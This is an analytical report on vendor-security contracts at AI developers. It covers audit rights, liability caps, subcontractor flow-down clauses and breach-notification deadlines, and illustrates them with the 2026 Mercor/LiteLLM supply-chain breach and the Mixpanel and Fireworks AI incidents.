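Buyers often accept someone else's audit instead of doing their own. Google may accept a SOC 2 report, ISO 27001 certificate or similar report from the previous 12 months if it has the same scope and an officer of the vendor certifies in writing that there are no known material changes. The officer's statement covers the period since the audit, as a bridge letter would. Microsoft may accept a SOC 2 report for its security requirements if the auditor's opinion has no qualifications.

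When OpenAI is the seller, it also offers reports, giving customers summary details of its SOC 2 audits and penetration tests on request. A company with many customers cannot easily let each of them inspect its systems, and so many inspections would themselves create a security risk. A report is a reasonable substitute for an inspection if it covers the systems that hold the buyer's data.

Buyers can also jointly appoint one auditor and split the bill. If three developers use the same labelling firm and an inspection costs $60,000, each pays $20,000 and the vendor hosts one visit instead of three. The auditor works for the buyers, so it has less reason to be lenient than one chosen by the vendor. It could give all three developers its findings on shared systems and report on each developer's private workspace only to that developer.

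OpenAI's right to appoint an auditor would let it choose the same auditor as its rivals, but the vendor would have to agree to any sharing of findings because section 20 requires confidentiality. The developers would also have to tell each other that they use the vendor, which some may consider too sensitive.

### When a vendor breaks the contract

The fastest remedy is to stop the vendor's access, though neither this nor ending the contract recovers information that has already leaked. Google can suspend access immediately if it reasonably determines that the vendor isn't complying, and can end the contract if the vendor fails to correct a material violation within a reasonable time. Anthropic can end the contract immediately if the vendor violates its confidentiality and security terms, and can also end it at any time without a reason.

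Under the reimbursement clause, OpenAI can recover certain out-of-pocket costs, such as legally required notices, call centres and credit monitoring, if an incident results from a vendor's violation of the security terms. These costs arise when personal data leaks. If marking instructions leaked instead, OpenAI might have nobody to notify and almost nothing to claim under this clause. It would have to sue for its wider losses under the main agreement.

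Google's terms for larger outsourcing vendors go further. The vendor must reimburse direct losses from an incident it is responsible for and, if Google has good reason to end the contract, the reasonable cost of moving the work elsewhere. After more than one incident within 90 days, Google can make the vendor pay for an assessment by a security firm that Google approves.

An indemnity is a promise to cover the cost of claims by other people. Under Anthropic's agreement, the vendor would have to defend Anthropic and pay its costs if the vendor's security failure leaked people's data and they sued. The indemnity would not cover business Anthropic lost because a rival copied its methods, since that loss is Anthropic's own.

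A liability cap limits the total that one party can recover from the other. Anthropic generally caps liability at the amount payable under the agreement and excludes lost profits, but neither limit applies to breaches of confidentiality and security. Microsoft's template lifts the vendor's cap for "Claims" arising from the use of Microsoft's material to train AI without consent. It defines "Claims" as third-party claims and the resulting costs, so Microsoft's own losses may still fall under the cap.

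Insurance can help a vendor pay claims. Anthropic requires vendors to carry general liability, employer's liability and umbrella policies with limits of at least $1 million each. It requires cyber insurance only if the statement of work adds it. A general liability policy that covers injury and property damage may not cover stolen training methods.

### A loss larger than the cap

As an illustration, suppose a labelling vendor earns $20 million a year from a developer, and the contract caps the vendor's liability at one year's fees. If the developer's training methods leaked, rivals could copy years of work and the developer would lose $500 million. Supervised workspaces would cost the vendor $1 million a year and reduce the annual chance of a leak from 4% to 2%.

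The spending would reduce the developer's and vendor's combined expected loss by $10 million a year (2% × $500 million), ten times its cost. But the vendor compares the cost only with what it would have to pay itself. If L is the loss, K the cap and A the most the vendor can pay, halving the risk is worth this much to the vendor each year:

(0.04 − 0.02) × the smallest of L, K and A.

| Situation | Cost of a leak to the vendor | Yearly value to the vendor of halving the risk |
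|---|---|---|
| Vendor pays the whole loss | $500 million | $10 million |
| Cap of one year's fees | $20 million | $0.4 million |
| No cap, but the vendor has only $15 million | $15 million | $0.3 million |
| Cap of one year's fees, plus $40 million in lost future profits | $60 million | $1.2 million |

With the cap alone, the vendor would spend $1 million to save $0.4 million, so it has no financial reason to buy the workspaces. The spending would pay for itself only if the cap exceeded $50 million. Removing the cap would not help if the vendor had only $15 million. Insurance would increase the amount available to the developer, but it could further weaken the vendor's incentive unless the insurer charged more for poor security.

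The prospect of losing customers can change the vendor's decision. If a leak would also cost the vendor $40 million in future profits, the workspaces would be worth $1.2 million to it, which is more than they cost. But if the developer could trace only half of all leaks to the vendor, that value would fall to $0.6 million, and the vendor would again save money by not buying them.

In this example, the developer would do better to pay for the workspaces itself. Under the cap, it would bear $480 million of any loss, so spending $1 million on the workspaces would reduce its own expected loss by $9.6 million. It could add the $1 million to the vendor's fee and have the contract specifically require the workspaces, which it could then inspect.

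### Whether contract terms change what vendors do

The usual argument is that a vendor will obey security terms because breaking them would cost it more. That depends on four premises:

1. The duty is clear enough for both sides to recognize a violation.
2. The buyer is likely to detect one.
3. The buyer will impose the penalty.
4. The vendor can pay it.

Clarity is the easiest to achieve, since a buyer can replace "industry standard" with a number or a named practice wherever the difference matters.

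Detection is much harder, especially at labelling firms. The vendor controls most of the logs, and a freelancer who memorizes marking instructions leaves no trace in them. A developer may notice that a rival's model has improved without knowing why. The 2026 terms require vendors to tell OpenAI without delay about any gap in their compliance and to agree with OpenAI on a plan to fix it. But a vendor that expects to lose the contract for admitting a gap has good reason not to report it. OpenAI can make reporting safer by letting vendors fix the gaps they report promptly and terminating contracts only over gaps they conceal.

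A developer can credibly threaten a penalty only if it can do without the vendor. Meta did suspend its work with Mercor after the March breach, but Mercor's revenue still grew, which suggests that losing one large customer may not hurt a fast-growing vendor much. A developer has even less leverage over a cloud provider it cannot replace. Suing is also unattractive, because the developer would have to prove that the vendor caused the leak and put a value on methods it wants to keep secret.

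Microsoft makes one penalty more credible by automating it. Its purchasing tools block new in-scope orders from any vendor with a "Red" status, so no manager has to decide whether to punish a useful supplier. But a vendor can turn Red for missing the 90-day self-attestation deadline, and a vendor with poor security can stay Green if it submits the right documents. The block therefore gives vendors a stronger incentive to complete the paperwork than to improve their security.

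The assumption that the vendor can pay is the one most likely to fail when a developer's methods leak, because a small vendor may hold secrets worth many times its assets. Fines and damages may still work for ordinary incidents, where the vendor can afford breach notices and credit monitoring.

Some terms can work without penalties because the vendor has to meet them before it gets access. For professional services, OpenAI requires a staffing plan at least 15 days before an engagement begins and limits access to the people on the approved plan. The plan must exclude anyone doing similar work for another AI lab at the same time, unless OpenAI agrees in writing. OpenAI still has to trust the vendor about a person's other jobs, but where it issues the accounts itself, it can refuse one to anyone who isn't on the plan.

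## Flow-down clauses and subcontractor chains

A contract generally binds only the parties to it, a rule called privity of contract. Suppose a labelling vendor hires a translation firm to check answers in Korean, and someone at that firm sells the developer's marking instructions. The developer's contract is with the vendor, so the developer usually can't enforce its security terms against the translation firm, which never agreed to them.

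A flow-down clause requires the vendor to impose the same duties on its subcontractors. A subcontractor, such as a translation firm, owes those duties to the vendor, so the vendor has to check on it and sue it if necessary. A vendor that depends on the subcontractor may prefer not to do either. The developer can avoid relying on the vendor by signing a short agreement directly with the subcontractor, or by having the subcontract state that the developer may enforce it, which many legal systems allow. Both options take work for each subcontractor, so a developer would probably use them only for the few that handle its most sensitive material.

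Contracts often combine flow-down with other terms that do different jobs:

- **Consent.** The developer can approve or reject the translation firm before it starts work. Approval alone imposes no security duties on the firm.
- **A list of subcontractors.** The developer learns the firm's name and perhaps its country, but may have no power to object.
- **Liability for subcontractors.** The vendor pays for the firm's failures as if they were its own, even if it chose and supervised the firm carefully.

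Without the liability term, a vendor that copied the right duties into the subcontract may have done all it promised, even though the instructions leaked. The term gives the vendor a reason to choose subcontractors carefully. If the vendor owes the developer up to $20 million and can recover only $1 million from the translation firm, a bad choice could cost it $19 million.

### Four versions of the clause

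Article 28(4) of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, applies when a vendor that processes personal data for a buyer hires a subcontractor to do part of the processing. The vendor must bind the subcontractor by contract to "the same data protection obligations" it owes the buyer, and it stays fully liable to the buyer if the subcontractor fails to meet them. The article covers only personal data, so it would protect users' conversations but usually not marking instructions.

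Paragraph (m) of the US Department of Defense purchasing clause DFARS 252.204-7012 requires a contractor to copy the whole clause into certain subcontracts, changing only the names of the parties. ND-ISAC's *DFARS Clause 252.204-7012 Safeguarding Covered Defense Information and Cyber Incident Reporting* describes these as subcontracts that involve covered defense information or operationally critical support. A 2018 department presentation, quoted by the compliance company Exostar, adds that a subcontractor that refuses the clause must not receive covered defense information. PreVeil's *What is DFARS 7012?* notes that the clause still applies in full, although the department suspended a related requirement for outside assessments in July 2026.

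DORA, the EU's law on the digital resilience of financial firms, has separate rules on subcontracting technology services that support a firm's critical or important functions. Regulation Tomorrow's *Published in OJ Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/532 supplementing DORA* (2025) reports that they took effect on July 22, 2025. Article 4 of these rules requires the contract to identify which of these services the vendor may subcontract and on what conditions, according to Springlex's *Article 4 Conditions under which ICT services that support critical or important* (2025). The vendor is responsible for what its subcontractors provide. It must also tell the financial firm about material changes to its subcontracting, and in some circumstances the firm can end the contract.

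Section 13 of OpenAI's supplier terms requires a vendor to have written agreements with its sub-suppliers, with safeguards "at least as stringent" as those in the terms. The vendor must assess each sub-supplier before using it and at regular intervals afterwards. If OpenAI asks, the vendor must identify every critical sub-supplier, its country of origin and any key dependency.

| | What the vendor passes on | Buyer's control over subcontractors | Vendor's liability for them |
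|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR | The same data protection obligations | Permission in advance, or notice and a chance to object | Full |
| DFARS | The entire clause, unaltered | No general veto in the clause | Not covered in paragraph (m) |
| DORA | Security standards, audit rights and other listed terms | The contract identifies what the vendor may subcontract | Responsible for their services |
| OpenAI | Safeguards at least as stringent as OpenAI's | A list on request, and advance notice of material changes in dependencies | Not covered in section 13 |

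Copying a clause word for word prevents arguments about whether two sets of duties are equivalent, but it can give a small subcontractor duties it cannot meet. OpenAI's wording allows different safeguards if they are strict enough, so the vendor can judge them generously. Some duties are still impractical under this wording. If the translation firm's staff work from home, they can't meet OpenAI's video-surveillance rule any more than a labelling vendor's freelancers can.

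Exact wording matters for audit rights. If a vendor copies OpenAI's audit term into a subcontract and changes only the names, the right to inspect the subcontractor goes to the vendor, not to OpenAI. DORA's rules deal with this by requiring the subcontractor to give the financial firm the same access and audit rights as the vendor does. Under the DFARS clause, subcontractors report incidents directly to the Department of Defense and pass the report number up the chain, so the department does not have to wait for each company to tell the next.

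Subcontractors can hire subcontractors of their own. The DFARS clause expressly requires each company to include paragraph (m), so the duty to pass the clause on applies at every level. OpenAI's section 13 doesn't state this, but it can be read the same way, since safeguards as strict as OpenAI's would include section 13. Even an express duty becomes less reliable as the chain gets longer. If each company had a 90% chance of passing the terms on correctly, all three companies in a three-step chain would do so in only about 73% of cases (0.9³), and the developer would see little of what happened after the first step.

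### The Mercor breach

In March 2026 attackers got into Mercor through LiteLLM, open-source software that connects companies' programs to AI models. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) traces the attack to Trivy, a security scanner that LiteLLM used to check its own code. Attackers had compromised Trivy and apparently used it to steal the credentials for publishing LiteLLM.

On March 24 they uploaded two tampered versions to PyPI, a public site from which programmers download software. PyPI quarantined them after about 40 minutes. The versions contained malware that searched for passwords and keys, including those for cloud accounts, and sent them to the attackers. The OECD's *LiteLLM AI Supply Chain Attack Exposes 2,500+ Organizations Worldwide* (2026), an AI-generated entry in an incident database, puts the number of affected software pipelines at 434,000.

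Mercor was using the software. In its *Notice of Data Breach* (2026), a letter to affected contractors, the company wrote that the malware let an intruder into some of its systems from March 24 to 30, and that the intruder downloaded data. LiteLLM had posted a warning by March 26, at least four days before the intruder's access ended. Removing tampered software does not cancel the keys it has already stolen, and LiteLLM advised affected users to replace all their keys.

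Most details of the stolen data come from the hackers and from people suing Mercor. Lapsus$, an extortion gang, claimed to have taken as much as four terabytes. *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI* (Nolan, 2026) describes samples that appeared to include internal messages, support tickets and videos of contractors talking to Mercor's AI systems. The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026) summarizes court filings and hackers' claims that listed 939 gigabytes of source code, a 211-gigabyte user database, and about three terabytes of interview recordings and identity documents. AI developers were more concerned that the data might reveal how they selected training data, instructed labellers and trained their models, though this had not been confirmed when they began investigating.

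Meta paused its work with Mercor indefinitely, while OpenAI kept its projects running and investigated whether its training data had leaked, according to a WIRED report summarized in TechRepublic's *Meta Pauses Work With Mercor After LiteLLM-Linked Data Breach*. The Next Web reported that, by April 4, Anthropic had not commented publicly and Google was understood to be assessing the damage. The developers' potential losses may have differed because not all of Mercor's customers kept their work on its systems.

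Contractors began suing Mercor on April 1. HR Dive found at least four proposed class actions in a California federal court that month, and the Wall Street Journal later counted at least seven, in an article reproduced in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *USA AI startup Mercor sued over hiring practices and contractors data handling*. The claims include negligence and breach of an implied contract, according to SC Media's *Mercor subjected to several breach-related lawsuits*. The contractors had dealt directly with Mercor, so they could argue that it had implicitly promised to protect their data. One suit, which ComplianceHub.Wiki lists as filed in Texas on April 5, also names LiteLLM's maker and Delve. Contractors who never dealt with LiteLLM's maker would have a harder case against it, because they would need a claim that does not depend on a contract with it.

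On June 25, Mercor (2026) announced that it had completed its investigation. It said the effect on customers' information was "very limited" because many customers work on their own platforms. It also said that only a very limited subset of its nearly five million experts had lost sensitive information. The lawsuits' figure of more than 40,000 people could be consistent with that, since 40,000 is about 0.8% of five million, but a breach affecting that many people would still be large.

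Mercor added that "all frontier labs" had increased their work with it in recent months. That is hard to reconcile with the headline of Dina's article two weeks later, according to which Mercor had lost its work for Meta because of the breach. Mercor may not count Meta as a frontier lab, or Meta may have returned by then. Mercor had a commercial reason to present the damage as small and its customers as loyal, while plaintiffs and extortionists had reasons to make the damage look large.

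### Open-source software as a fourth party

LiteLLM was a fourth party to the developers because their vendor, Mercor, depended on it. It was probably not a subcontractor. A subcontractor agrees to do part of the vendor's work, whereas anyone can download an open-source library without its makers knowing. LiteLLM publishes its open-source code under the MIT licence, which lets people use the code but provides it "as is", without any warranty. Without a subcontract, a flow-down clause in Mercor's contracts would not have bound LiteLLM, or Trivy, which was one step further down the chain.

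Mercor's contracts with AI developers are not public, but OpenAI's published terms suggest how such a contract might apply. Section 13 covers subcontractors and "critical sub-suppliers" that support the vendor's software or services. If an open-source library counts as a critical sub-supplier, the vendor needs a written agreement with its makers, and probably with the makers of many other libraries, most of whom have no reason to sign. A vendor would almost certainly read the term as excluding such libraries, in which case the flow-down duty would not cover the software that caused the breach.

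Duties that apply to the vendor itself look more useful, though not all of them would have helped. OpenAI's section 8 requires automated scanning of the outside code that a vendor uses. Scanners mostly compare that code with lists of known flaws, which don't include newly tampered releases. LiteLLM was already doing this kind of scanning, and the attackers got in through the scanner.

OpenAI's section 9 requires vendors to block network traffic they have not specifically permitted. The malware sent the stolen credentials to a web address that did not belong to LiteLLM, so a vendor following this rule would probably have blocked the transfer, regardless of what LiteLLM's makers had promised. Section 13 requires vendors to tell OpenAI promptly about a vulnerability that could endanger its data, even if they don't yet know whether any data has leaked.

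OpenAI would find it difficult to recover money because its reimbursement clause applies only if the vendor's own violation led to the incident. A vendor that automatically installed the latest version of LiteLLM took a risk, but OpenAI would have to show that this fell below "industry standard" practice. Mercor told Nolan that it was "one of thousands of companies" affected, and a vendor could use that number to argue that installing new versions automatically was standard in the industry.

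LiteLLM suffered a second attack on October 21. Martin (2026), in *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users*, reports that the company had accidentally published a key in May and removed the file without revoking the key. An attacker used the key to take control of the company's code and release another tampered version. Users downloaded it about 49,000 times in roughly two hours, and the attacker was testing stolen cloud credentials within hours of the release. By October 26, no organization had publicly confirmed a breach from it. This time the failure was an ordinary one that a contract could have addressed, since OpenAI requires its vendors to have a procedure for revoking compromised keys. But LiteLLM owed no such duty to people who had downloaded the software for free.

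### Shared vendors and shared software

Meta, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have all been clients of the vendor Mercor. Someone who breaks into a vendor with several such clients may be able to collect competing developers' methods in one place. Each developer can set strict contract terms for its own data, but it cannot control how attractive the vendor becomes to thieves as more rivals sign up.

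Splitting labelling work among vendors helps less than it seems to. Suppose each vendor has an independent 2% annual chance of a breach. A developer that uses one vendor has a 2% chance each year of losing all the data it shares. If it divides the work equally among three, it has a 5.9% chance (1 − 0.98³) of losing at least a third. The expected loss is the same if the damage is proportional to the data taken. But if a third of the labelling instructions is enough to reveal most of the developer's method, splitting makes that exposure more likely.

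Different vendors may also depend on the same software. The Next Web reports that programmers download LiteLLM 97 million times a month and that an estimated 36% of cloud environments contain it. If each vendor independently had a 36% chance of using it, a developer with ten vendors would have a 99% chance (1 − 0.64¹⁰) of depending on it through at least one. A developer with 50 vendors would on average depend on it through 18. The share could be higher among an AI developer's vendors, which are more likely than most companies to connect their programs to AI models. Replacing Mercor with another labelling firm would not necessarily have removed LiteLLM from the chain.

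The Next Web reports that Trivy, one step further back in the chain, gave attackers access to more than 1,000 business software environments. Earlier, in 2023, a criminal gang exploited a flaw in the file-transfer tool MOVEit. Nolan writes that the gang breached hundreds of organizations and affected nearly 100 million people. These figures show how many organizations one flaw can reach when none of them has a contract that covers it, but they do not measure how many fourth parties a typical company has.

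### Knowing, shortening and narrowing the chain

A software inventory, or software bill of materials, lists a program's components and their versions. With an up-to-date inventory, a vendor can check in minutes whether it uses a compromised component. In May 2026 attackers published malicious versions of more than 170 software packages, including one from the AI company Mistral. LiteLLM's *Security Update* on the attack reported that LiteLLM was unaffected because it did not use Mistral's package. A developer could test whether a vendor can answer that quickly by naming a random component and asking which of the vendor's systems contain it.

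An inventory speeds up the response to an attack but does not prevent one. It can also have gaps. Trivy checked LiteLLM's code but was not part of the finished product, so an inventory of the product would have left it out. Even after a three-month investigation, Mercor told contractors in a letter that LiteLLM was a "code scanning tool", which describes Trivy.

Vendors can prevent some attacks by pinning each component to a specific version and waiting before they install a newer one. The tampered releases were available for about 40 minutes in March and two hours in October, so a one-day wait would have avoided both. Waiting works only if someone else finds the malware first, and it delays fixes for genuine flaws. But a day is short compared with the 15 days OpenAI allows consultants for critical flaws, and the contract could make an exception for emergencies. A developer can check that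 a vendor complies by comparing its installation records with public release dates.

A vendor can also pay for a supported version of open-source software, which gives it a contract with the maker. The March attack did not affect LiteLLM's hosted service. *LiteLLM release v1.107.0 Compromised* (Dholakia, Jaffer et al., 2026) reports that the October attack did not affect customers of LiteLLM's private enterprise release. They were safe because LiteLLM delivered those versions separately, regardless of what their contracts promised. A paying vendor still needs to check the maker. LiteLLM, for example, had obtained its security certificates through Delve.

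Limits on tiers of subcontractors work better for human labour than for software. A developer might let a labelling vendor hire subcontractors but forbid those firms to subcontract further. If each of 50 vendors had ten subcontractors and each of those had ten more, the limit would remove 5,000 companies that the developer could not realistically assess. A similar limit on software would be impossible to obey because nearly every modern program contains outside components. Large cloud providers are also unlikely to accept one.

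The most dependable remedy is to let the vendor hold less of the developer's data. If experts sign in to a workspace that the developer runs, the marking instructions and answers can stay on the developer's systems, and a breach at the vendor exposes little unless the attacker also steals working logins. Mercor credits this arrangement with limiting the damage to its customers. However, the Wall Street Journal's article lists screenshots of workers' computers among the data allegedly exposed. A vendor that monitors its contractors by taking screenshots may be storing copies of the developer's tasks even when all the work takes place on the developer's platform. The developer would need to forbid such screenshots or keep them on its own systems too.

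## Breach-notification deadlines and cooperation after an incident

After a breach at a vendor, a developer can cancel stolen keys, cut off the vendor's access and warn the people whose data leaked. It can do this only once it knows about the breach, and the vendor usually finds out first. Contracts therefore set a notification deadline by which the vendor must tell the developer about a security incident.

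### The parts of a notification clause

OpenAI requires vendors to send written notice "without undue delay", and no later than 48 hours after becoming aware of a security incident. Anthropic promises its own business customers the same 48-hour deadline. How well this protects a buyer depends on how the contract defines an incident, when the 48 hours start and what the notice must contain.

OpenAI's definition covers any "actual or suspected" unauthorized access to its data, including access through the systems of a vendor's sub-processors. Including suspected access is valuable because a clause limited to confirmed breaches would let a vendor investigate for weeks before the notification period began. But the terms don't specify how strong a suspicion has to be, so it's unclear which of the alerts that security software raises every day would count.

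The terms also leave "becoming aware" undefined. Suppose an engineer sees a strange login on Monday, a manager confirms on Tuesday that it was an intruder, and a lawyer decides on Friday that it counts as an incident. The vendor could argue that the clock started on any of those days. Under the GDPR, the European Data Protection Board treats a company as aware once it is reasonably certain that an incident has compromised personal data. OpenAI's clock should start earlier, since suspicion is enough. However, any clock that starts with awareness favours a vendor that doesn't look for intruders. A buyer can limit this by starting the clock when anyone working for the vendor notices the problem, then checking the logs for the first alert.

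OpenAI asks vendors for the available details it needs to meet its own duties under data protection law. That works for a leak of user records, but if only marking instructions leaked, the law would require no details, so a vendor could arguably comply with a one-sentence notice. A developer would do better to specifically ask vendors to report which files and keys the intruder reached, when, and whether the intruder still has access.

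Finally, the clause gives OpenAI "sole discretion" over the timing, content and manner of notices to affected people, but it doesn't clearly cover a vendor's statements to the press. A buyer may also care about those statements, which can name it as a customer. Claims Journal's *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026) quotes a Fireworks spokesperson who named Notion and Cursor as customers with whom the company was managing its breach.

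### Cooperation after the notice

To respond properly to an incident, the buyer needs notice from the vendor, logs, a copy of the affected data and often access for its own investigators. A contract should therefore treat cooperation as a separate duty from notification.

OpenAI's vendors must hand over audit logs on request, record which named person took each administrative action, and keep logs from intrusion-detection systems for at least a year. The terms set no deadline for handing over logs and don't expressly require a copy of any stolen data. OpenAI may also review a vendor's records and facilities, but it must first give reasonable notice, which suits a planned audit better than an emergency.

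The US defence clause DFARS 252.204-7012 requires a contractor to preserve images of the affected systems for at least 90 days and, if the Department of Defense asks, to give it access for forensic analysis. Without a duty like this, a vendor rushing to restore its service might wipe machines that hold evidence of what the intruder took.

### Duties to customers and duties to regulators

Most legal deadlines require a company to tell a regulator. They don't ensure that a vendor tells its customer in time.

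| Rule | Who tells whom | When the clock starts | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's supplier terms | Vendor tells OpenAI | Vendor becomes aware of an actual or suspected incident | 48 hours |
| GDPR, Article 33(1) | Company responsible for the data tells the data protection regulator | It becomes aware of a personal data breach | 72 hours where feasible, unless a risk to people is unlikely |
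| GDPR, Article 33(2) | Vendor processing the data tells that company | Vendor becomes aware | Without undue delay |
| DFARS 252.204-7012 | Contractor or subcontractor tells the Department of Defense | It discovers a cyber incident | 72 hours |
| DORA | Financial firm tells its regulator | It classifies an incident as major | 4 hours, and normally no more than 24 hours after becoming aware; further reports follow |
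| NIS2, the EU's cybersecurity directive | Company in a covered sector tells a national authority | It becomes aware of a significant incident | 24 hours for a warning, 72 hours for a fuller notice, then a final report within a month |
| US bank incident rule | Bank tells its regulator | It determines that a sufficiently serious incident has occurred | 36 hours |
| US bank incident rule | Vendor tells the bank | Vendor determines that an incident has disrupted its service, or probably will, for four hours or more | As soon as possible |
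| CIRCIA, the US critical-infrastructure reporting law | Covered company tells CISA, the US cybersecurity agency | It reasonably believes a covered incident has occurred | 72 hours, or 24 hours after paying a ransom, once CISA's final rule is in effect |

The two laws that require a vendor to notify its customer, the GDPR and the bank rule, don't set a fixed number of hours for doing so. The bank rule also may not require notice when a thief copies a bank's data without interrupting the service. A buyer that wants a definite deadline has to put one in the contract. An AI developer has a further reason to do so, since a leak of marking instructions would often fall outside all these laws.

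The GDPR's notification deadline may change. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed giving companies 96 hours to report a breach and requiring them to report only breaches likely to put people at high risk.

### Mixpanel

OpenAI used the analytics company Mixpanel to study how people used the website for its API, which lets developers connect their own software to OpenAI's models. Mixpanel said it detected a phishing campaign against its staff on November 8, 2025. OpenAI's *What to know about a recent Mixpanel security incident* (2025) gives November 9 as the day Mixpanel learned that an attacker had got in and exported a dataset. The two dates are compatible, but a contractual notification period would start on a different day depending on which event triggered it.

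Mixpanel told OpenAI that it was investigating, and on November 25 it supplied the affected dataset. OpenAI doesn't give the date of the first notice. If Mixpanel sent it on November 9 or within the following 48 hours, OpenAI waited 14 to 16 days to find out whose data the attacker had. Mixpanel could therefore have met a strict notification deadline while OpenAI still didn't know whom to warn.

The day after it received the dataset, OpenAI published an account of the incident and began contacting those affected. The data included names, email addresses, approximate locations and account identifiers, but no passwords, keys or chats. OpenAI therefore warned people to watch for phishing and did not advise them to change their passwords. It also stopped using Mixpanel and began a wider review of its vendors.

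On December 19 OpenAI corrected its published account, adding that the breach had also affected a limited number of ChatGPT users who had submitted help-centre tickets or logged in to the API website. It had already notified those users individually.

The terms that bound Mixpanel are not public. OpenAI's current supplier terms date from June 2025, but Mixpanel may have signed an earlier version or supplied its own contract. Requiring Mixpanel to hand over affected data within a few days of identifying it would have addressed the delay more directly than a shorter notification deadline.

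### Fireworks AI

*Fireworks AI更新安全事件通报* (杨, 2026) reports that the inference provider Fireworks AI published its first bulletin on October 9, 2026, three days after it found someone misusing its internal credentials. According to David's summary of the bulletin, Fireworks reported that the intruder had reached keys and tokens that customers had stored for evaluation jobs. Fireworks had no evidence at that point of access to customers' models, datasets, training data or inference traffic.

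A month later, in a November 9 update, Fireworks added account and billing information to its earlier disclosure, along with datasets and incomplete models for a limited set of customers. It also disclosed a second intrusion. Greig (2026) reports in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* that on October 23 attackers hit a cloud provider hosting Fireworks' research machines, and the next day used it to reach Fireworks' development machines. A person familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that this breach included tens of thousands of files, some of them containing customer data.

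Three customers learned about their losses in quite different ways:

| Customer | First notice from the vendor | How the customer learned what leaked | When it told the people affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uber | October 9 | Its own investigation, by October 13 | Notice dated November 10 |
| Notion | November 2 | Fireworks confirmed the final dataset on November 8 | November 9 |
| Cursor | No date given | Its own monitoring and investigation | From October 30 |

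David notes that no public statement confirms that a single intrusion caused all three losses. Uber's notice doesn't name the provider. Reuters' *Uber Says US Drivers' License Data Stolen In Data Breach* (2026) credits TechCrunch with identifying Fireworks.

In David's timeline, Fireworks found the misuse on October 6, the intruder read Uber's data on October 7, and Fireworks told Uber on October 9. A warning on October 6 might have let Uber close the connection before the intruder read the data, but one sent at the end of a 48-hour limit, on October 8, would have been too late. Fireworks may not have known on October 6 that the intruder could reach Uber's data, in which case even an immediate notice to known victims would not have helped Uber.

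Faster notice from Fireworks would also have done little to speed up the warning to drivers. Uber's notice to them was dated 35 days after Fireworks discovered the breach. Fireworks took three of those days to notify Uber, and Uber took another four to investigate. The other 28 came after Uber knew that personal information was involved. Uber may have needed some of that time to identify the people affected, because the stolen files were images of licences. CyberSec24's *Uber Breach Exposes 149,346 Driver’s License Records* (2026) puts the number of people at almost 150,000.

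Most of the delay in notifying Notion's customers came before Notion received the final dataset. Notion's *Fireworks AI incident* (2026) reports that the first notice concerned a small dataset that turned out to contain only synthetic test data. Notion disconnected its systems by the next morning anyway and deleted all its data at Fireworks a day later. But on November 6, Fireworks warned that the intruder might have reached customer data. Notion contacted affected customers the day after it received the final dataset.

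Notion's quick reaction to an apparently harmless leak looks sensible in hindsight, but deleting the data was riskier because the deleted files could have been the best record of what the intruder was able to read. Before any data is deleted, a buyer should have the vendor save a copy somewhere the intruder can't reach.

Cursor's *An update on our recent security incident* says Cursor's own monitoring detected the intruder. Cursor cancelled the key it had issued to Fireworks, but the intruder had also used credentials from the exposed records to access more of Cursor's tools. The tampered Claude Code extension appeared on October 29 and stayed available for about 11 hours. A notice that named only the Fireworks key would therefore have left Cursor with much of the work still to do.

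### Delay along a chain

News of a breach at a vendor's subcontractor can take much longer to reach the developer than news of a breach at the vendor itself, because the two companies' deadlines run one after the other. If the subcontractor has 48 hours to tell the vendor, and the vendor then has 48 hours to tell the developer, both can meet their deadlines and the developer may still not hear until four days after the subcontractor learned of the breach.

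More generally, if D is the time the first company takes to detect the breach and h₁ to hₙ are the limits at each link, the longest the developer should have to wait after the break-in is

D + h₁ + h₂ + … + hₙ.

If detection takes ten days, the two 48-hour limits bring the wait to 14 days. Halving the detection time would save five days, compared with only two from halving both limits.

The European Data Protection Board generally considers a company aware of a vendor's breach once the vendor informs it, so the developer's 72 hours to notify the regulator would start on the fourth day. The regulator could therefore learn of the breach a week after the subcontractor did, even if everyone met their deadlines.

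The Fireworks case may include a real chain of this kind. The cloud provider was attacked on October 23, Fireworks told Notion on November 2, and Notion told its customers on November 9. If Notion's data leaked through that attack, which the public accounts don't confirm, its customers heard 17 days after the attack. A 48-hour limit on each of the three notices would have allowed six days, plus the time to detect the attack.

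A developer can shorten the chain by requiring subcontractors to notify it and the vendor at the same time, much as defence subcontractors report directly to the Department of Defense. In the two-link example, this reduces the total from four days to two. The subcontractor would need to know whose data it holds, though, and some vendors prefer to keep their customers' names secret. Alternatively, the vendor can give its subcontractors 24 hours to report, which reduces the total to three days. The contract can also treat the vendor as aware of an incident as soon as its subcontractor is. The vendor then bears the risk of a slow subcontractor and has a reason to demand faster notice.

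### What a notice can still prevent

A breach notice is useful for stopping further theft and limiting the use of what has already been stolen. It can't prevent the breach it reports or recover marking instructions that a rival has already read.

Prompt notice is most valuable for keys, which become useless once their owner cancels them. Fireworks linked its breach to "LLMjacking", in which criminals steal access to AI models and resell it while the victim pays the bill. Greig cites Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, which saw fraudulent charges above $100,000 a day in some cases. At that rate, a four-day chain of notices would cost the victim $400,000 before it knew to cancel a key. Personal data is harder to protect after a breach because people can't easily change their names or dates of birth, but a warning can make them more suspicious of a convincing phishing email.

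Developers can also rely less on notices. After the attack, Cursor expanded the network restrictions that stop a stolen key from working elsewhere. Monitoring the use of a vendor's key may reveal an intruder before the vendor does, as it did for Cursor but not for Uber.

### Short deadlines and early mistakes

The usual objection to short deadlines is that early notices contain errors, and several of these did. Fireworks' first bulletin reported no evidence of access to datasets, but Fireworks later found that the intruder had reached some. Cursor's *Security notice* of October 29 listed only version 2.1.313 of the extension as malicious, and a later update added 2.1.312. A user who had installed 2.1.312 and relied on the first notice could have concluded that their computer was safe.

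After a similar incident in April, Vercel, a company that hosts websites, first identified a limited subset of affected customers and advised them to replace their credentials immediately. It then expanded its review (Vercel, 2026). Customers outside the first group could have taken the lack of a notice to mean they were unaffected.

These errors all understated the damage. Waiting would have avoided them, but it would also have left every customer uninformed for longer. The greater danger is that readers mistake "we have found no evidence of access" for "the intruder had no access". A vendor can reduce this risk by listing what it has not yet checked.

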